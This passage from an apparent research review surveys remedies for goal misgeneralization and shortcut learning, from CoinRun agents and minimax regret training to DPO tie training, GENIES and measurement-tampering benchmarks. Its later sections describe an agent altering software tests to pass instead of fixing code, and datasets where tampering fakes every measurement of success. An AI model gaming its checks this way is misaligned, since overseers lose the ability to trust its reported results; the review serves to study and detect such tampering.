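3. ACE compared the new images with the training records and produced two *reward hypotheses*, which are functions that estimate whether a situation deserves reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
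4. A person could look at a high-scoring image for each hypothesis and pick the correct one. This choice supplies a single bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two hypotheses instead of having a human choose between them. The researchers also tested a simple rule that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

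| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Lead over the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right rule | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The rule of always moving right does well because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small lead over this rule could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin.

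The paper describes ACE's result as more than a fourfold improvement, since 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. That ratio is large mainly because the standard agent barely beat the simple rule. The share of levels where the agent missed the coin fell more modestly, by just under a third, from 40.87 to 28.30 percent. With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of each rate is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of levels doesn't explain the gain. But the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

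ACE carried over to an agent so directly because it only had to classify cases as rewarded or unrewarded. Its inputs were pairs of recent images with a grey bar that encoded the action the agent took. Ordinary reinforcement learning was then used to learn which actions to take.

In most of the images, the agent would have been at neither the coin nor the end of the level, so both hypotheses should predict no reward, an important difference from the images in HappyFaces and Waterbirds. If the hypotheses made different predictions for one image per level, the mix rate would be 50 in 2,500, or 2 percent. The lowest rate in the later image and text experiments of Daniels and colleagues was 10 percent. ACE may therefore have succeeded here under harder conditions than in those experiments, although the CoinRun paper doesn't give the actual rate.

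### Did ACE solve the problem?

Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun challenge. They add that ACE should solve many similar test problems and could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to seek the coin without receiving a reward that distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, but the broader claims go well beyond this evidence.

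ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of these misses may reflect a lack of skill, since monsters and lava can kill an agent that is heading for the coin. The paper does not compare ACE with an agent trained with the true reward on levels with randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained.

CoinRun also makes the human's choice easy, because there are two plausible goals and a picture of an agent touching a coin is easy to distinguish from one of an agent at a wall. In Keys and Chests, a person who sees an agent pick up a key might not be able to tell whether this was a mistake. Keys are useful only until the agent has enough of them, so the answer depends on the rest of the level.

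The method also needs levels in which the two goals require different behavior. If developers have such levels and can calculate the correct reward in them, they don't need ACE, because they can add the levels to ordinary training. In the original CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels was enough to greatly reduce the problem. ACE is useful when developers can obtain such levels but can't calculate the reward. Even then, the result may depend on which levels they have. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best learning algorithm for this family of methods depends on the unlabeled data, and Armstrong and colleagues tried only random coin positions.

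The biggest gap in the CoinRun paper's evidence on prediction is that it tests no rival method. The paper discusses DivDis, which was already available, but doesn't run it. With only one method's score, we can't tell whether CoinRun ranks methods in the same order as Waterbirds or HappyFaces.

Independent researchers couldn't easily fill this gap in 2023, because ACE was proprietary and the CoinRun paper didn't give its loss function. Daniels and colleagues published a loss function for ACE in 2025, so a replication is now possible, though the CoinRun paper has too little detail to establish whether the earlier version used the same function.

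### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a different case, where training already includes a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Their approach closely resembles group DRO, which gives more weight to the group of examples where a classifier does worst. It uses levels instead of groups, and nobody has to label them because an *adversary*, a part of the training program, searches for the levels where the agent has the most to gain.

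The adversary measures this using *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. Let V(π; θ) be the average score of policy π in level θ under the intended goal. Then

regret(π; θ) = the largest V(π′; θ) that any policy π′ can achieve − V(π; θ).

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it.

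An example with invented numbers shows how this can change which policy wins. Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and a perfect agent would score 1 in every level. Policy A pursues the proxy goal skillfully, while policy B pursues the intended goal a little less skillfully.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in ordinary levels | 1 | 0.98 |
| Score in distinguishing levels | 0 | 0.98 |
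| Average score in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Largest regret in any level | 1 | 0.02 |

Training that maximizes the average score prefers A, while minimax regret training strongly prefers B.

Ordinary training can end with an agent that pursues the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare enough (α ≤ ε), as the theorem in the previous section showed. A companion theorem guarantees that minimax regret training avoids this. Let V(π; new) be the average score of policy π on the levels after the shift, let V*(new) be the best possible average there, and let ε again be how far from perfect the training procedure may end up. If the largest regret of π is within ε of the smallest value any policy can achieve, then

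V(π; new) ≥ V*(new) − ε.

If ε is 0.02 in the example, ordinary training could end with policy A. Minimax regret training could not, because any policy it permits loses at most 0.02, whatever the new mix of levels.

The minimax result holds because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels.

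The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a coin is behind one of two doors, the agent has time to open only one, and nothing shows which is right. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 wherever the coin is, and no policy has a smaller worst case. If the coin is always behind the left door after the shift, always opening that door would score 1 and guessing would average 0.5, but minimax training does not favor the better policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the bound on the loss then grows from ε to ε plus the gap between these scores, here 0.5.

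The adversary must choose levels by regret rather than by low score, because an adversary that looked for the lowest scores could pick levels that nobody can solve, such as a maze with walls all around the target. An unsolvable level has zero regret, because the best possible score there is also zero. When the researchers tried choosing by low score in one of their mazes, for most training mixes about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

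### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a mouse in 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the share had to be before ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the fixed mix, produced an agent that pursued the intended goal.

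| Environment | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Their low scores therefore came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a loss of skill.

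The researchers compared ordinary training with two existing ways of approximating the adversary. *Prioritized level replay* stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

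Both methods require knowing the best possible score in each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is feasible in a small maze, or estimated it as the highest score the agent had reached there.

In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of the adversary prevented the failure when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three environments even at 0.001 percent, or one level in 100,000. The weaker versions failed too once distinguishing levels became rare enough.

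In Cheese on a Dish, longer ordinary training gradually overcame the problem when 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Estimated regret failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent can open at most three chests whether a level has many keys or many chests, but chests are harder to find in the many-key levels, which have only three. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in a many-key level and averages one, its estimated regret (its best result so far minus its average) is 1 − 1 = 0, ignoring the cost of delay. Its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. In a many-chest level, it may have once opened three chests and now average 2.5, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary will then choose the many-chest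 level, although the agent has much more to learn from the other one. Large, realistic tasks probably have the same problem, because nobody can calculate the best possible score in them.

### What the method assumes

Minimax regret training doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but training must be able to reach levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one. When the training mix contained none and the edits couldn't create any, the adversary had nothing to select and the agents misgeneralized. When ACCEL could also move the cheese, it prevented the failure even though the original mix contained no such levels. Someone still had to decide to make the cheese movable. That choice is obvious in a maze, but in a large simulation the feature that matters may be one nobody thought to vary.

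Group DRO has the same limit, and Lee and colleagues expected it to fail under complete correlation. They predicted the kind of failure from the information the method uses, without needing a benchmark score.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that research on shortcuts in classifiers makes the same assumption about labels, and that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. An adversary could worsen the effects of such an error. If a flaw in the reward allows very high scores in some strange level, an agent that behaves as intended there has high measured regret, so the adversary will keep training it on that level until the agent exploits the flaw.

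ACE and minimax regret training therefore suit different situations. In CoinRun, ACE used new levels without any reward, but a person had to choose between goals. Minimax regret training needs no human input during training, but it does need a correct reward in every level it selects.

Another parallel with image datasets is that the results of ordinary training depend heavily on how easy a test's designers made the shortcut to learn. The agent in Cheese on a Dish received the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The researchers deliberately included six copies of the dish grid and one of the cheese grid. With one copy of each, all the methods, including ordinary training, were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.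 In Hidayat's image experiments, a network similarly switched between the shortcut and the intended feature depending on how hard the backgrounds were to memorize.

### Asking an expert

If developers can't obtain distinguishing levels before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of each level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

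Some versions asked for help when the agent was unsure which action to take, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All of these did better than an agent without help. However, the agent usually asked only after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, because it had learned to go right and was sure of what to do while the way was clear.

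The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, especially with the internal representation. But asking the expert for help at random times, just as often, clearly beat the methods based on uncertain actions and roughly matched the best detector. So much of the benefit came from having an expert take some steps early in the level, and little came from recognizing that something had changed.

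To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. One received the raw image, and the other received only the first agent's internal representation.

| What the controller saw | Requests for help when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
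| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

Both controllers did far better than the other methods, and even better than the expert alone. But only the controller that saw the raw image had learned to react to the coin. The other tended to ask for help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin.

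Last-layer retraining, another remedy for classifiers, succeeds on Waterbirds because a network that relies on the background has usually learned to recognize the bird too. If the CoinRun agent never learned to represent the coin, retraining its last layer would not help, and good results on Waterbirds would wrongly suggest that the remedy works on agents.

The evidence is indirect, though. A controller might ignore information about the coin because asking near ledges works well enough. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed visible coins a little less often than invisible ones, which suggests some sensitivity to the coin. A more direct test would freeze the agent's network and train a new last layer to predict the coin's position.

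### Describing the goal in words

An instruction such as "get the coin" names the object that matters, while a reward only measures how well an agent did. Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam explores giving agents such instructions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the approach as using natural-language task descriptions to influence an agent's inductive biases in favor of the intended goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes feedback from a language model as another remedy.

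An instruction doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If an agent hears "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the end, it could learn that the phrase means "go right". The agent has to learn what "coin" means elsewhere, such as from other tasks or a language model's earlier training. This prior learning affects how an agent interprets new words. In Hill and colleagues' experiments with made-up words, agents that had learned different sets of words applied a new word to different features of the same object. Language can move the problem from the reward to the agent's understanding of the instruction, where it may be easier or harder to solve.

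### The missing comparison

A brief search of work published since mid-2025 found no study that runs the same set of remedies on both shortcut datasets and agent tasks. Several come close. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on images and text, but not on a reinforcement learning agent. Brown and Young used agents' training to predict what they would pursue, but tested no remedies. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of preventing unwanted generalization, but mainly targeted a failure of language models.

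Researchers could extend the CoinRun experiment into such a study fairly easily by giving the same 50 levels to ACE, DivDis and D-BAT, having each method produce two reward hypotheses, and training agents on the hypotheses a person selects. The image and text results suggest that if only a few percent of the saved images distinguish the two goals, ACE with a low assumed mix rate should do best. DivDis should do worse because it works best at a mix rate of about 50 percent, and D-BAT should do poorly because it works best when the goals disagree about every image.

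Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so a random guess would get the ranking right one time in six. A convincing study would need more methods, several training runs for each, and more than one game. It should also include ordinary training on levels with the true reward, to show how well an agent could do if its developers had that information.

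## Controlled shortcut tests in language models

Text suits shortcut tests because a language model can write passages with almost any combination of features. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of small tests that pit features against each other, instead of building one dataset around one shortcut. They can also more easily check whether a ranking from one test holds when the model, the training method or the task changes.

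### Which of two features does a model learn?

A 2026 study from the AI safety organization Redwood Research set up contests of this kind. In one example, every training passage in class X was Spanish computer code and every passage in class Y was English prose, so the labels didn't show whether language or code determined the class. The author then tested the trained classifiers on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features pointed to different classes, and the classifiers followed the language.

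The study covered 37 features, including language, emotional tone, medical topics, lying, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. These form 666 pairs, and the author could build datasets for 663 of them. Each pair had two contests, because its features can be combined in two ways (Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, for example), for a total of 1,326. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

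The author compared two main kinds of classifier. One was the language model itself, fine-tuned as a whole to answer X or Y. The other was a *probe*, a simple linear classifier fitted to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading a passage), with the model left unchanged.

To score a contest between features A and B, the author used log-odds. This is the natural logarithm of the probability of the answer that A implies, divided by the probability of the answer that B implies. Each feature then received one number, its *strength*, chosen so that as nearly as possible

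average log-odds of following A rather than B = strength of A − strength of B.

If A had a strength of 7 and B a strength of 4 (invented numbers), the log-odds that the classifier follows A would be 3, which is odds of about 20 to 1. These strength scores work much like the Elo scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' preferences.

When the scores were fitted without one pair and then used to predict it, they picked the right winner in 92.4 percent of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5 percent for probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4 percent of the time for fine-tuning and 99.7 percent for probes.

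For probes, there is a fairly simple explanation. Suppose that changing feature A shifts a passage's average activation by a fixed vector d_A, and changing B shifts it by d_B. The two training classes then differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A test passage that combines A's value from class X with B's value from class Y lies (d_A − d_B)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is

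(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B)/2 = (‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²)/2.

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If the shifts have lengths 3 and 2, the score is 2.5 in favor of A. The strengths for fine-tuning matched these shift sizes much less closely, and the author couldn't determine why.

Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest features, while leetspeak and language were among the strongest. In the test that pitted lying against emotional tone, one passage was unemotional and completely false, claiming among other things that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier sorted it by its flat tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Someone who trains a lie detector on lies from one source and true statements from another could easily end up with a detector of writing style.

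### Changing the model or the training method

The strengths ranked similarly in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation between Qwen3-1.7B and four other models was 0.98 or 0.99 for probe results and between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning. The lowest fine-tuning correlation was with a model 19 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B. Another model, with 27 billion parameters, picked up all the safety-related features better than Qwen3-1.7B did in fine-tuning, especially harmful advice.

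Changing the training method made much more difference. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between probe strengths and fine-tuning strengths was only 0.63. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the two methods would agree about 72 percent of the time on which of two randomly chosen features was stronger. The correlation had been 0.87 on an earlier list of 21 features, but it fell after the author added more safety features and planted strings, such as random characters. Someone who had stopped at 21 features would have concluded that probes and fine-tuned models have nearly the same biases.

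The study's remedies also had more effect on fine-tuned classifiers than on probes. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers toward it, including in most cases where that feature had been losing, but barely affected probes. (A related technique, inoculation prompting, names a harmful behavior during training to suppress it later.) Making the losing feature more intense, such as by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 units of log-odds on average and probes by 0.22. Clear wins were often by 5 to 20 units, so even a 3.7-unit shift rarely changed the result unless the contest was close.

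Labeled exceptions helped with both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. This fits the earlier comparison, in which CoinRun's exceptions made up a smaller share of the training data than Waterbirds' but were more numerous and helped more. In another experiment, the author added a whole group of exceptions, such as English code labeled as code, and tested on the remaining combination. The classifier learned the intended feature in 69 percent of pairs. It consistently failed when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7 units, mostly in pairs where the intended feature was a safety behavior such as lying. A remedy that works in a test with a weak shortcut could therefore fail when the shortcut is strong.

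Giving each feature a single strength doesn't fully explain which feature a classifier learns. Fine-tuned classifiers learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40 percent of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

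The author also warns that AI systems carried out most of the experiments, following the author's ideas, and that the author didn't review the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being right. The main worry is the quality of the passages, most of which a language model wrote. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any individual figure.

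### Why more preference data may not remove a shortcut

Chatbots usually learn from preferences as well as examples. A person or another AI system compares two responses to the same prompt, and a method such as *direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. If better responses also tend to be longer, the model can learn to favor length.

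Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask whether enough data would solve this problem. They analyze a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Let Δ list the differences between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one, and let *w* be the change in the weights during training. The DPO loss for one pair is

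−log σ(β × *w* · Δ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. As long as the score differences are small, unlimited data leads approximately to the weights that satisfy

(average of ΔΔᵀ) × *w* = (2/β) × (average of Δ).

With quality as the intended feature and length as the shortcut, solving this for the weight on length gives

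*w*_length = (2/β) × (V_q × M_l − C × M_q) / (V_q × V_l − C²).

M_q and M_l are the average amounts by which the preferred response exceeds the other in quality and length. V_q and V_l are the average squared differences in quality and length, and C is the average product of the two differences. The formula doesn't depend on the number of training pairs, so more data of the same kind only brings the model's weight closer to this value.

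The shortcut can gain weight in two ways. Preferred responses may be longer on average, which raises M_l. Length may also be correlated with quality, which makes C nonzero and gives length some of the weight that should go to quality.

One important exception to the theorem is that the weight on length is zero if V_q × M_l equals C × M_q, which means that preferred responses are longer by exactly as much as their higher quality would predict. This happens if annotators judge only quality, their random errors are of the kind that DPO's loss assumes, and the model can measure quality perfectly. Length then adds no information about which response won. In practice, models measure quality imperfectly, so a shortcut will often add some information. How much weight it keeps depends on how imperfect that measurement is, and correlation with quality alone isn't enough to give it weight.

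Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on data that strongly favored the shortcut. The noise in the main shortcut feature had a scale of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the intended features. When they reversed the shortcut correlation in the test data, the network chose the better option only about 25 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help.

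### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is *tie training*. Developers collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, pick the "winner" of each pair at random, and add these pairs to the ordinary preference data. If *m* is the model's score difference for a tie, multiplied by β, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ × [log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)].

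This is 0.693 when *m* is 0 and 0.813 when *m* is 1 or −1, so training pushes the model to score the two responses equally. Because the responses are equal in quality, the model can do this only by putting less weight on the features that differ, and nobody has to know what those features are.

In the formula for *w*_length, adding ties shrinks M_q, M_l, V_q and C by the same factor, but V_l falls less or even rises because the ties still differ in length. The table shows the effect with invented numbers. Both average leads are 0.1, both average squared differences are 1, C is 0.5 and β is 1. A model given only quality would assign it a weight of 0.200.

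| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 30% ties, with an average squared length difference of 1 | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| 30% ties, with an average squared length difference of 5 | 0.183 | 0.035 |

Tie training reduces the weight on length and restores some of the weight that quality had lost. In the neural network test, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25 to about 70 percent with enough data.

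Moya and colleagues then tried the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which was better. In training, the better hotel also had a newer building, a larger lobby, more employees and other irrelevant advantages. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it.

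| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the shortcuts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in the shortcuts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties saw more data, but this can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of ties under the reversed correlation. Tie training didn't make the model ignore the shortcuts completely. If it had, accuracy should have been about the same in all three tests. The experiment compared tie training only with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show how tie training compares with other remedies.

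The method just changes the dataset until the correlation is weaker, and critics can object to that. Adding CoinRun levels with the coin in new places does the same, and such a change is still useful if developers can make it with little effort. Ties take less work than deliberate counterexamples in one respect, because developers don't have to identify the shortcut. The ties also don't have to be exact, since near ties were good enough in the neural network and hotel experiments.

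A more serious problem is that someone has to judge which responses are equally good. Suppose a quick look gives a fairly accurate idea of a response's quality, and a careful review gives a more accurate one. Ties based on careful reviews can teach the model to ignore features that fool only the quick judge, but they can't correct for anything that also fools the careful reviewer, such as a persuasive mistake in a field the reviewer doesn't know well. Tie training therefore helps much more with misgeneralization than with feedback that is itself wrong.

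### Which ties are worth adding?

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary preferences and then pick the ties with the largest score differences, because a tie that the model already scores equally has nothing to correct. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a tie's expected benefit is proportional to *m* × tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the score difference. This expression equals 0.12 when *m* is 0.5 and 1.52 when *m* is 2, so quadrupling the difference increases the expected benefit about twelvefold.

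The researchers tested this on a version of the hotel task and on a task that used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses. In the second task, the safe response always won, and the researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training with 500 ties.

| How the ties were chosen | Hotels | Emojis |
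|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest score difference | 92.1% | 68.4% |

They also tried a rule that needs more computation, which estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on the shortcut. Both rules beat random selection on both tasks whenever they chose only some of the available ties. The two rules did about equally well on hotels, but the one that needs less computation did better on emojis. Both tasks used the same small model and training method, so the results don't show whether the advantage over random selection would hold with a different model or method.

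The researchers made all these ties by editing a shortcut they had planted. With natural preference data, they would need a way to change a response without changing its quality, and they leave this problem open.

### Comparing training methods under the same shortcuts

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some standard training methods are less vulnerable to spurious correlations than others. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct responses, with DPO and KTO, in which it learns from preferences. The tests used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

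The researchers built nine training datasets for three kinds of task: math problems, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. In one document dataset, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date. In one math dataset, all the correct answers were between 1 and 5. The planted pattern affected either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. Training three models with each of three methods on every dataset at both levels produced 162 trained models.

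The ranking of training methods reversed between document questions and math. On document questions with word or date shortcuts, supervised fine-tuning tended to score about 40 to 48 percent, compared with 30 to 34 percent for DPO and KTO. On math, DPO and KTO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning at both levels. A developer who chose a method from the math results would have picked one of the worse methods for document questions, even with the same base models. The constrained-instruction results didn't help much with the choice, because nearly all the models did badly on two of the three datasets.

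Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the shortcut. Shuieh and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning scored better on document questions, but its scores fell more sharply as the share of shortcut examples rose. In some math tests, accuracy increased with more shortcut examples. All of the study's training data contained a planted pattern, so it's hard to separate a method's resistance to shortcuts from its general suitability for the task.

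The Redwood Research study found more agreement between training methods. When one feature was much stronger than the other, models trained with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning learned the same one. The two findings are compatible, because two methods can teach a model the same shortcut and still differ in how well they teach it arithmetic. Ranking methods by overall accuracy can therefore give a different order than ranking them by which cue the model follows, even on the same data.

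### GENIES and the wind tunnel

An earlier paper, *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), was motivated by the hope that artificial tests can predict behavior where nobody can check it. It studied *reward models*, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. People can check a shopping list for a healthy meal, but they may be unable to check a plan for a major scientific advance. Developers would then have to rely on the reward model's judgment carrying over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The paper proposed estimating how well it would carry over by testing changes that people can check, such as moving from easy to hard math problems, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels.

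Clymer and colleagues created 69 distribution shifts, and models did well on some of them. For example, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to judge programming answers was 84 percent accurate on US history. But more targeted tests suggested that the models often hadn't learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction. Many failed when a prompt mentioned a reward, such as $100, for giving the wrong answer. The researchers found that the models tended to prefer text that was easy to predict, which partly explains both results. Good answers about history are usually more predictable than bad ones, so a model with this preference can judge them well without understanding the instruction.

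The 15 hardest shifts became the GENIES benchmark. Several methods that use a model's internal representations did better on it than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. But Mass Mean Shift, the best known of these, was among the methods that scored at or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

LoRA did much better when the researchers allowed training on examples from the new situation. It was then the best of seven methods on 81 percent of the target datasets, while Mass Mean Shift was best on 13 percent. A comparison on familiar data would thus have favored LoRA, even though it did worse when the models had to generalize.

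GENIES's rules exclude some of the methods this comparison most needs. A method may use only one example from the new situation at a time, but ACE and DivDis learn from batches of unlabeled examples. The rules also restrict adding or generating training data, which would rule out most forms of tie training. These restrictions preserve the analogy with situations that nobody can check, but GENIES therefore can't test whether the rankings from image datasets carry over to reward models. Its 2023 scores are also too old to indicate how current models would perform.

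### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering detection is closer to a problem that developers may face with AI agents. An agent rewarded for passing software tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the software. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which a detector has to distinguish real successes from cases where tampering made every measurement positive. The intended feature is whether the desired outcome happened, and the shortcut is whether all the measurements are positive.

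Each dataset has two parts. In the *trusted* part, the measurements are always right, so the shortcut and the intended feature are perfectly correlated. The *untrusted* part contains harder cases, some with tampering, and the detector gets the measurements but not the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after some Python code runs | The list's shine, hardness and printed description |
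| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of a revised version of the text |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description says | The results of its tests |

The researchers rated each detector by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

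The method that did best overall, *probing for evidence of tampering*, makes use of failed attempts. Suppose a thief removes the diamond and replaces it with an equally hard rock, but forgets about the shine. The hardness measurement is positive and the shine measurement is negative, so something suspicious has probably happened. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements.
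2. Train a probe on its activations to distinguish untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, where no tampering occurred.
3. Use the probe to look for similar signs in cases where all the measurements are positive.

This method beat the simple baselines on the first three datasets, but on function correctness the simple baselines did better than the probing methods. Roger and colleagues consider the diamond dataset the least realistic of the four and function correctness the closest to a problem that developers will soon face. The ranking of methods on the diamond dataset therefore poorly predicted their ranking on function correctness.

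The difference has at least two reasons. The function dataset contains no failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, and even a relatively large model had trouble predicting its measurements. The researchers also used a different language model for each dataset, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

One of the baselines resembles last-layer retraining, which worked well on Waterbirds. It trains a new probe on the trusted cases, using the activations of a model trained to predict measurements. On generated stories, it scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake successes above real ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trusted cases contain no exceptions to the shortcut, unlike the balanced set used for Waterbirds. But the result shows how a remedy can fail when a new task lacks the information it relied on.

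### ACE and DivDis against a specialized method

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the diamond and story datasets, using eight random seeds. Probing for evidence of tampering scored highest on both, with 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. ACE was within 0.01 of it on diamonds and further behind on stories. DivDis did worse than ACE on both, especially on stories, but beat the baselines.

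ACE and DivDis used less information than the specialized method. They treated the untrusted cases as unlabeled and ignored their measurements, while the specialized method relied on finding conflicting measurements. If an agent were skilled enough never to leave behind a failed attempt, the specialized method would have no training examples, but ACE could still be used.

The image and text benchmarks would also have predicted the order of ACE and DivDis. About 10 percent of the untrusted cases were fake successes, and at such a low mix rate, ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 had beaten DivDis on those benchmarks. This is a rare case in which a ranking from standard shortcut datasets held on a very different task. But it is only one comparison between two methods, and a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. Daniels and colleagues also adapted ACE to the task, using the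 fact that the agent never tampers when the real outcome is good.

The same method can score differently when different research teams test it. For probing for evidence of tampering, Daniels and colleagues reported 0.985 and 0.961, while Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random starting weights and the order of the training data explain the difference, but they aren't sure. The gap on stories was 0.10, so comparing two methods using scores from different papers could easily rank them in the wrong order.

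## Misgeneralization in language models trained for real use

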